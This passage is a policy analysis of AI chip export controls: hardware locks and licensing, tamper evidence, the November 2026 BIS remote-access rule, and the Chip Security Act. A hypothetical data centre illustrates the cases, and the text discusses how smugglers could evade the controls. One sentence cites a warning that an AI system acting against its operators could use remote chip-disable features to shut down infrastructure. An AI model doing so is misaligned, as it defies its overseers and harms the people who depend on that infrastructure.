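Ansari gives the signed verification of large training runs a low rating partly because the protected mode on AI chips, which hides code and data even from the machine's owner, did not work across several chips at once. This reason may be out of date. It comes from an April 2025 account, and Nvidia had already suggested by then that its next generation of chips would add the feature. The claim needs to be checked against the newer chips.

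The case against network limits is stronger. Nobody has published a limit on network speed that would prevent frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing, and training methods that need less communication make such a limit harder to find.

Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A manufacturer could privately be further along than the ratings suggest. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

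Even a finished design would take years to make a difference, because developers would keep using older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034. FlexHEG's designers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks feasible for anything built into the silicon.

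### A casual buyer, a smuggling firm and a state

How well a lock holds depends partly on how many chips one successful attack can unlock. Anyone who obtained the regulator's secret key could issue valid licences for every chip that accepts it. A flaw in signed firmware can let an attacker unlock every chip that runs that version. An attack on a chip's circuits normally unlocks only that chip.

A casual buyer with a few second-hand chips, or a company that wants to avoid the paperwork, would mostly try to change the software. Signed firmware and licences tied to one chip should stop most of these attempts, which Ansari considers manageable with existing techniques. The danger is that someone else finds a flaw and publishes it. Petrie (2024) warns that the owner of a chip last updated before the flaw was fixed could exploit it indefinitely. Compulsory updates would help only if the flaw didn't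 let the owner skip them.

A smuggling firm can hire specialists and buy laboratory equipment to unlock chips. Petrie's 2025 paper takes as its main threat a secret project with $1 billion that aims to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Such a project could certainly unlock some of them, so the cost per chip is what matters. As an invented example, suppose a firm has smuggled 2,400 chips worth $30,000 each, unlocking one costs $5,000, and one attempt in five ruins the chip. The firm would spend $12 million on the work and lose $14.4 million worth of chips, which together come to more than a third of the cargo's value. Some smugglers would give up at that price, though others would pass it on to their customers. A software flaw that unlocked all the chips at once would remove almost the entire cost.

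Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to physically alter thousands of chips one by one. However, O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming cards for AI work in data centres, which suggest that buyers will pay for modification on a large scale. The workers may not have had to defeat any lock comparable to a security block. O'Gara and colleagues also note that the microscopes and other tools for attacking chips are becoming cheaper.

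A state that holds the chips can tamper with them in its own laboratories and may not care who finds out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quotes a hardware-security expert who said that researchers had broken the protections of every hardware security module, a device built to guard secret keys, that they had got hold of. This is one unnamed person's generalisation, but it agrees with RAND's finding, quoted by Ansari, that the H100's existing protections do not cover physical attacks on the processor's operation. The same chip has to run AI work and enforce the limits on it, so its designers must trade security against speed, cost and release dates.

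If all the chips shared one secret, a state that extracted it from one chip could unlock thousands. The main design in Petrie's 2025 paper avoids this because its security blocks contain only the regulator's public key, which cannot be used to sign a licence. But a state that took one chip apart might discover a flaw common to the whole design. It could also plant a weakness during design or manufacture that would affect an entire production run. Ansari considers a planted weakness a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of security block so that one discovery would not defeat them all.

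A lock that a state can break may still deter resale. If the state needs weeks of laboratory work for each chip, it can unlock a few hundred for its own use, but a reseller in the same country cannot offer unlocked chips at a normal price. The deterrent disappears if the state finds a software method and shares it with its companies. An export control meant to keep chips out of a military laboratory therefore needs a much stronger lock than one meant to stop a commercial black market.

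### Making tampering visible

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers, but not all, can afford. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it. A simple example is a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a mark.

Tamper evidence works well against an owner who needs many chips and fears discovery. Suppose Selat had tampered with 200 of its 4,000 chips. An inspector who examined 60 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Selat could reduce that risk by altering very few chips, but then it would gain little.

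For this reason, Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware as the standard for treaties, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. CNAS would also begin with tamper evidence and work towards tamper-proofing for cases where inspectors cannot visit. That order seems sensible, but the analogy doesn't fit smuggled chips. Nuclear inspectors visit sites that governments have declared. If smuggled chips are kept in a warehouse that inspectors don't know about, no inspector will see a broken seal, so the seal won't deter tampering.

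Evidence of tampering is also not enough when the lock is meant to limit what someone can do in the future. Petrie and Aarne explain that a state might honour an agreement for years and then openly break the locks on all its chips. Inspectors would know at once but could not undo it. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the attacker got past the lock.

That makes false alarms expensive. If each chip's sensors gave a false alarm once in ten years on average, Selat's 4,000 chips would produce 400 a year, more than one a day. Inspectors would have more work if the enclosure only recorded each alarm, but if it destroyed the chip, Selat would lose a tenth of its chips every year.

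### When the lock stops lawful users

A lock on every AI chip could also stop people who have done nothing wrong. The simplest way this could happen is an outage at the regulator. Suppose Selat's licences last 11.6 days, their expiry dates are spread evenly and the company has no spares. If the regulator's computers failed, about 345 of its 4,000 chips would stop on the first day and half would stop within six days. With one spare licence for each chip, Selat could continue for at least 11.6 days, but if the regulator discovered that someone was training a dangerous model on Selat's chips, the last chip might then take 23 days to stop. Longer licences would also reduce the harm from an outage but slow an emergency stop.

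The security blocks would add to the load on the licensing service. In one case Petrie calculates, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. He suggests making licences valid for several days and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand.

If attackers destroyed every copy of the regulator's secret key, nobody could issue another licence and the chips would eventually stop for good. Keeping backup copies in several places reduces this risk but gives thieves more places to steal the key from. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign each licence. If any two of three regulators had to sign, a thief would need two keys, and the regulators could still issue licences if one key were lost.

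A thief who stole the licensing key could unlock chips. The main harm to lawful users would come from the repair. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the regulator's public key through an update, but every owner would have to install the update and obtain new licences. In the security blocks, the public key is a permanent part of the circuit, so Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

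Theft of the manufacturer's own signing key would be more dangerous. The thief could sign firmware that lets chips run without a licence, or that stops them from running at all. He would still have to install it on other people's machines, perhaps by breaking into the service that distributes updates. Sastry and colleagues warn that if chips can be disabled remotely, attackers, or even an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use that ability to shut down computing infrastructure.

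An accidental error in an update could do the same, for example by making the firmware reject every new licence. Selat's chips would pass their tests on the day of the update, then stop one after another as their current licences ran out. If the update had also advanced the rollback counter, Selat could not reinstall the previous version, because the chips would reject it as out of date. Selat would then have to wait for the manufacturer to release a corrected version for all 4,000 chips.

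## How do rules tied to customers and accounts work?

Suspending a customer's account does less collateral damage than locking chips, but it depends on the data centre knowing who the customer is. Until November 2026, however, American controls on AI chips dealt mainly with who could buy them. (In this section, a "licence" is an export licence from BIS, not an operating licence for a chip.)

### Why renting escaped a rule on sales

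Suppose a supplier lawfully ships H100s to Selat Compute in Johor, and Selat rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore software firm whose parent is in Shanghai. The chips stay in Johor, while the firm sends its code and data over the network and gets back a trained model. BIS had advised that such a service fell outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

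In October 2023, BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. Another law firm, Sheppard, explains in *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) that BIS did not specify whether this included renting. Chinese companies therefore appeared to be able to rent, in nearby countries, the chips they were barred from buying. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Sheppard suspects that smugglers sent some of those chips on to China, but companies had less reason to smuggle chips while renting them seemed legal.

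### What a cloud provider can see

Besides its records of chip use and network traffic, Selat knows the name on the contract, who pays the bills and from which bank, and how much power the chips draw. It can calculate the most computation a customer could have done from the number of chips and how long they have been running. A thousand H100s can perform at most about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in six weeks, which is about 4 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked executive order of 2023. Selat can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations on its machines without looking at any code.

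Selat normally can't see what its customers' work is for. Customers encrypt their data, and a customer who rents whole servers installs its own software on them. Selat's engineers could often find a way to read the machines' memory, because they control the building and the hardware. But contracts usually forbid this, and few businesses would put trade secrets on a machine if they expected its owner to read them.

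The customer may also not be the one using the chips. Some firms rent chips in bulk and sublet them, and Selat's records would show only the firm subletting them. The records are useful for limiting how much computing a known customer gets, but much less useful for finding out who is behind an unknown one.

### From hackers' servers to AI training

The US government first became interested in cloud customers because of hacking. Foreign hackers would briefly rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

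In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed customer checks for AI compute, modeled on banks' checks on their clients. Cloud providers would check customers who wanted more than a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that it covered frontier developers but not most other customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit or withdraw a customer's compute at any time.

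In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that covered both hacking and AI. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks had no compute threshold, unlike those in Egan and Heim's scheme, so they would have applied to a foreigner renting one small server.

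The AI part of the proposal came from the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by then and appears not to have issued one since. The Biden administration had just published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exemptions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

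### The rule of November 2026

BIS returned to the problem of rented chips on 15 November, when it announced a new rule. It filed the text the next day. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before the announcement amid allegations about a suspected Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the affair. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

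The official text is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This interim final rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS continued to collect comments. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, in line with a recent executive order.

Under the main provision, a supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to what this report calls restricted companies. These are companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others), and companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS judges each application on its merits. "Knowledge" includes being aware of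 a high probability, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

The duty also applies to whoever has the chips later. If Selat had been renting 700 H100s to the Singapore firm and raised the number to 1,000 in December 2026, Selat would need a licence. BIS counts the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in export law for passing goods on within a foreign country, even though no chip would have moved. Suppliers who ship chips without a licence have to warn buyers about this duty.

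American companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad, according to WilmerHale. But the rule doesn't cover chips installed in data centres inside the United States, Sheppard notes, because those chips have not been exported. A Shanghai company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, though the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

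BIS added two controls on other routes to the same computing power. The first requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling unusually high there. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Selat has no such parent, so its supplier would need a licence to send it more chips even if Selat dropped the Singapore firm. The second control makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip designs made in a foreign factory. The factory generally needs a licence unless the chip's designer is on an approved list or meets conditions that depend partly on where the designer is based.

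### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

The earlier figure of about 750 H100s is rounded. Officially, BIS counts multiply-accumulate steps, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition, and doubles the result before multiplying by the bit length. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 chips are within the limit and 758 are over it. Using 8-bit numbers would not change the answer, because the H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Sheppard worked out the equivalent for several products, using manufacturers' figures:

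| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit applies to the chips that restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. Selat has 4,000 H100s, or about 63 million TPP, but only the 1,000 rented to the Singapore firm count. Those come to 15.8 million TPP, about a third over the limit. Selat could get below the limit by taking back 243 chips.

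The method for counting several restricted customers is less clear. WilmerHale and Sheppard describe the limit as covering access by "companies", which suggests adding the customers together, while other summaries refer to "a company". Two Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would exceed the limit only if their chips were counted together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold, though that figure applied to shipments, not rentals. At 40 per cent of full speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS can reply that it also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from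 many small rentals.

### Asking the data centre about its customers

BIS has little direct power over a company in Johor such as Selat, but Selat depends on suppliers who need to comply with American law, so BIS makes the suppliers ask the questions. Before shipping, a supplier is supposed to get details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The supplier has to keep records of the answers and be able to show them to BIS.

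In this case, the supplier would ask Selat who rents its chips. Selat would have to produce the Singapore firm's ownership papers, which trace its ownership to Shanghai, and report that the firm has 1,000 H100s. The supplier would then know that it needed a licence under the main provision.

If Selat refused to answer, or didn't know, its supplier would take a serious legal risk by shipping the chips anyway. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. This seems to me the strongest part of the rule, because it gives both sides a reason to find out the answer. But it only works on data centres that want more chips, since one that already has all it needs can ignore its supplier's questions for years.

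Some data centre operators may be unable to answer even if they want to. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator may need to know who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to that information.

### The exemption for recommendations, and the 90 days

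A data centre may provide any amount of compute to a restricted company without a licence if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system". This is software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the videos a social network shows next. BIS does not consider such systems the same threat to national security. The systems can't be designed or used to generate new content, and whoever relies on the exemption has to file a report with BIS.

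The exemption depends on the kind of work, which a provider normally can't see. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s to recommend shoes and uses them at night to train a chatbot. It would lose the exemption, because the definition requires exclusive use. But Selat might see only that the chips were busy at night, and training a recommender system also keeps chips busy. Unless the customer agrees to inspections or technical verification, Selat has to rely largely on what the customer says.

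Data centres that were providing restricted companies with more than the limit before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For Selat, this could mean losing its supply of new chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift.

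### Shell companies and split orders

A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can hide who is really renting the chips. Suppose the Shanghai parent sells its Singapore subsidiary to a local businessman, who keeps renting the 1,000 chips and uses them to train models for the Shanghai company. The ownership papers would no longer show a Chinese parent. The rule still covers this arrangement. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that it also applies when an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it. But Selat still has to find out about a private agreement between two other companies.

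BIS keeps a list of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it soon suspended the change. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a listed company can use a subsidiary with a different name, and a supplier who only compares names with the list will miss it. The remote-access rule avoids this weakness because it depends on where the ultimate parent is based, whether or not the parent is listed.

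A customer can also split its order. This is hard within a single company's network, because BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as if they were one. If Selat had a second site in Indonesia and ran both as a single pool, 500 H100s at each would count as 1,000. Software alone can link the sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating restricted customers' compute from the rest.

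Splitting an order among competitors is easier. A company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,500, with no provider over the limit. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about thirteen months. The company would have to coordinate the ten sites over the internet, using the still unproven low-communication training methods. BIS might well consider the sites linked if the company joined them into one cluster, but each provider would see only its own 750 chips.

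Providers can do a fair amount to counter the cruder attempts at evasion. They can look customers up in company registers and check whether payments come from the customer's own bank account. A firm founded last month, with no product and no staff, should have to explain why it wants 700 H100 chips. If two supposedly unrelated customers share an administrator, or their chips constantly exchange large amounts of data with each other, they are probably one customer. Contracts can forbid subletting, require customers to name their own clients, and allow the provider to suspend an account while it investigates.

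None of this would expose an order split among ten competitors. Someone would have to compare their records, which is one argument for reporting to a central authority, as Egan and Heim proposed. Nvidia might also be able to compare them, because it supplies many of these data centres, directly or through server makers, and under the new rule suppliers should be collecting information about customers from all of them. It is unclear whether privacy law would let Nvidia pool that information. A determined company could still order through ten shell companies, each with a different owner, but each shell company would have to pass its own check.

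### Did BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip over a network is none of these in the ordinary sense, so BIS's earlier advice did not restrict cloud services. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its powers to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

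WilmerHale argues that BIS's support for the bill suggests the agency thought it needed a new law. BIS now presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is that BIS already restricts shipments according to what the recipient will do with the goods, and renting compute to a restricted company is one such use. This seems reasonable for new shipments, where BIS attaches a condition to a chip crossing a border. It is harder to defend for chips that arrived lawfully years ago and haven't moved since, because BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer", which looks much more like regulating the service itself.

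BIS also now maintains that the October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in China always covered some rentals, those where a restricted company was the only user of a data centre's compute or used more than half of it. If a data centre with 600 H100s rented 400 of them to a Chinese company, the rental would total 6.3 million TPP, well under the new threshold. But the company would have two-thirds of the compute, so on BIS's reading the supplier should have had a licence all along. Selat's Singapore customer uses only a quarter of its 4,000 chips, so it would not meet this test.

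BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Sheppard objects that this makes the ban retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past deployments as "contestable". The companies have a fair complaint, since BIS had published advice that computing services fell outside its rules and not said clearly that AI chips were different. An operator deciding whether to report itself has to guess whether a court would accept BIS's new reading of the rule.

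### Checking who uses a finished model

Some AI developers run their own identity checks for a different purpose. OpenAI, for example, restricts some help with finding weaknesses in software because attackers could also use it. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, users who verify their identity can get fuller access for defensive work.

A check like OpenAI's controls the use of a capability that already exists, while a check on who rents chips mainly controls who can build or run their own models, so neither can replace the other. A hacker who asks a hosted model for help uses far too little compute to reach the 758-chip threshold. A company that trains its own model on rented chips doesn't have to pass OpenAI's check. And someone who downloads a publicly released model can run it on a few dozen rented chips without facing either check, unless the cloud provider checks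 small customers too.

The November rule brings the two kinds of check closer together, because BIS also counts compute that an unrestricted customer uses to provide models to restricted companies. Suppose a developer in Singapore, with no Chinese owner, rents 1,000 of Selat's H100s to run a chatbot and sells access to businesses in China. Selat would have to find out who uses the chatbot, but only the developer has the list of users.

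## What would the US Chip Security Act require, and why do chipmakers and foreign buyers object?

Checks on a data centre's customers do little about chips already resold to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would address those chips by making the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, require some way to check where exported AI chips are. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, so it could become law within weeks.

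### How many chips reach China illegally?

Supporters of the bill cite an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, gives this figure without a range or a method in *The Chip Security Act*, its reply to the bill's critics. The figure matches the middle of a 2025 CNAS estimate, which ran from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 were H100s in one cluster, working at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. But smuggled chips end up with many different buyers, so either figure overstates what one developer could do with them.

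Criminal cases give firmer but much lower numbers. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* counts roughly six brought by the US Justice Department. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China. In another case, prosecutors charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with sending $510 million worth of servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia. The smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers to fool inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from the real ones. In August 2026, Taiwan charged a group with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million. One of the accused worked for Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

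These three cases total $710 million, much of it still only alleged. That is between a tenth and a seventh of the estimate for 2024 alone. Either investigators catch a small share of the smuggling or the estimate is too high, and these cases aren't enough to determine which.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, arguing that AI servers were too big and heavy to smuggle. In October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already had, the news site Infobae reports. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national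 security*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Smuggled chips could make up only a small part of China's total computing power. Nobody can show that without knowing how many chips smugglers moved, and estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of more than ten.

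Nvidia's record gives little reason to trust a supplier's own checks. The Business Times reports that about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on compliance with trade rules. Nvidia has said that by summer 2025 it had blacklisted Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the following eight months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is investigating.

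Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress argued in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that even a rough check of which country a chip is in would help BIS decide which chips to investigate first. It would separate those that are probably where they should be from those that need a closer look.

### From Foster's plan to the defence bill

The idea began with two proposals from Representative Bill Foster, who had designed chips as a particle physicist. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. His plan would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. The bill that eight House members introduced on 15 May dealt with chips' location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster's proposal to stop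 unlicensed chips from starting up survived only as a subject for research. The Senate version, from the Republican Tom Cotton, told officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, by 42 votes to none, a revised bill that allowed a year for the rules instead of six months. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for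 tougher China export controls in defense bill* adds that the White House had worked with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He gave it on 3 December, Eastland reports. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

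### What would the Commerce Department have to require?

In June, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga proposed a detailed text of the act as an amendment to the House defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Eastland's sources expect only minimal changes to the act in the final package. But negotiators may have started from the Senate's wording, so the deadlines and some details below could differ.

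The amendment covers AI chips already under export control, and computers containing them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary central processors, chips that mainly direct network traffic, and everything inside the United States. Every covered chip sent abroad, or transferred within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country the Commerce Department names.

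The name is misleading, because the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of four kinds:

- regular inspections or stock counts at the approved site;
- regular written declarations that all the chips are accounted for, meant mainly for American companies that keep control of their own chips abroad (the bill calls these attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip);
- timed checks against landmark servers, using software or firmware;
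- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress on the available methods by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and finish them by the end of 2027.

The June text gives Commerce more discretion than the committee's March text did. The March text required the checks "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June text requires them as far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so Commerce could recommend weak checks if it disliked strict ones.

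Suppose Selat Compute in Johor orders another 1,000 chips in 2028. Commerce could require each chip to verify its location by responding to a landmark server in Singapore, or it could accept a yearly count by an inspector. The 4,000 H100s that Selat already has would not need a security mechanism unless Selat transferred them to someone else.

Selat might still have to account for them. The June text lets Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. Such a record would amount to the central register that IAPS recommended, but the bill doesn't require one. The text doesn't define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the record would name only Selat or also the companies that rent its machines.

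### A report for every failed check?

The 2025 bill would have required exporters to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. News accounts, including The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, still describe the bill roughly that way. Under the June text, Commerce "may include" such a requirement in its final rule, but does not have to.

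The trigger for reporting has also changed. Companies might have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a restricted country, once they have had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also trigger a report. Failures to confirm a location would be much more common than evidence of diversion, because a slow network alone can make a chip fail a timed check even when it is in a permitted location.

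The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee's version BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. As an invented example, suppose the rule covered a million chips abroad and 1 per cent of them failed to confirm their location each year. That would produce 10,000 reports a year, or 1,000 for each new employee, who would also be writing regulations and processing export licences. One slow connection would usually explain many failures at once, which would make them easier to resolve. But Commerce would still need to allow generous time for repairs before a failure had to be reported.

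### The chip keeps running

Nothing in the bill would let anyone disable a chip. If a timed check suggested that one of Selat's chips was in Shenzhen, BIS could investigate and punish the people who sold it, but the chip would keep working for whoever had it.

The bill states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this an explicit ban on kill switches, but that slightly overstates the provision, which does not necessarily forbid Commerce from requiring them.

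The difference could matter in the bill's second stage. Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce would have to study improvements to the mechanisms, including ways to resist tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". For each method, it would have to estimate the effect on the chip's performance, any new weaknesses and the cost of defeating the method on a large scale. Commerce could then require the improved mechanisms within another two years. An official who wanted operating licences on chips might find some support in the words "unauthorized use", but would have trouble reconciling such licences with the clause on kill switches.

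### Is location checking ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also wanted the technology shown to work at global scale before any law required it.

The Action Fund replies that this argument is circular because the industry opposes deploying the checks, then cites the lack of deployment as evidence that they won't work. It points to working prototypes on the H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

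Foster has gone further, telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he has a reason to remember the conversations in its favour, but he would be embarrassed if Nvidia could show that its engineers had told him the opposite.

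The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Engineers can be confident that they can build a location check without knowing how often it would wrongly fail honest customers. Only a large trial would measure that error rate. The June text lets Commerce vary the requirements, so it could run a trial by starting with a single region. Checking chips sent to Malaysia for a few months, for example, would provide more information than another study.

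Trade groups also object that many data centres are air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), so their chips cannot respond to a landmark server. As the Action Fund points out, these sites can use inspections instead, but inspections have a poor record. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often carry out the existing inspections, even though they have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

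Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, criticises the bill as too weak here. "Periodic" inspections may be predictable, which would give the owner time to move incriminating equipment or, presumably, to borrow chips for the inspection. Nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice for this reason. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

MIT Technology Review considers timed checks the hardest of the bill's options to evade. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. If both are right, Commerce should reserve inspections for sites that have no network connection.

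### Backdoors, kill switches and the H20

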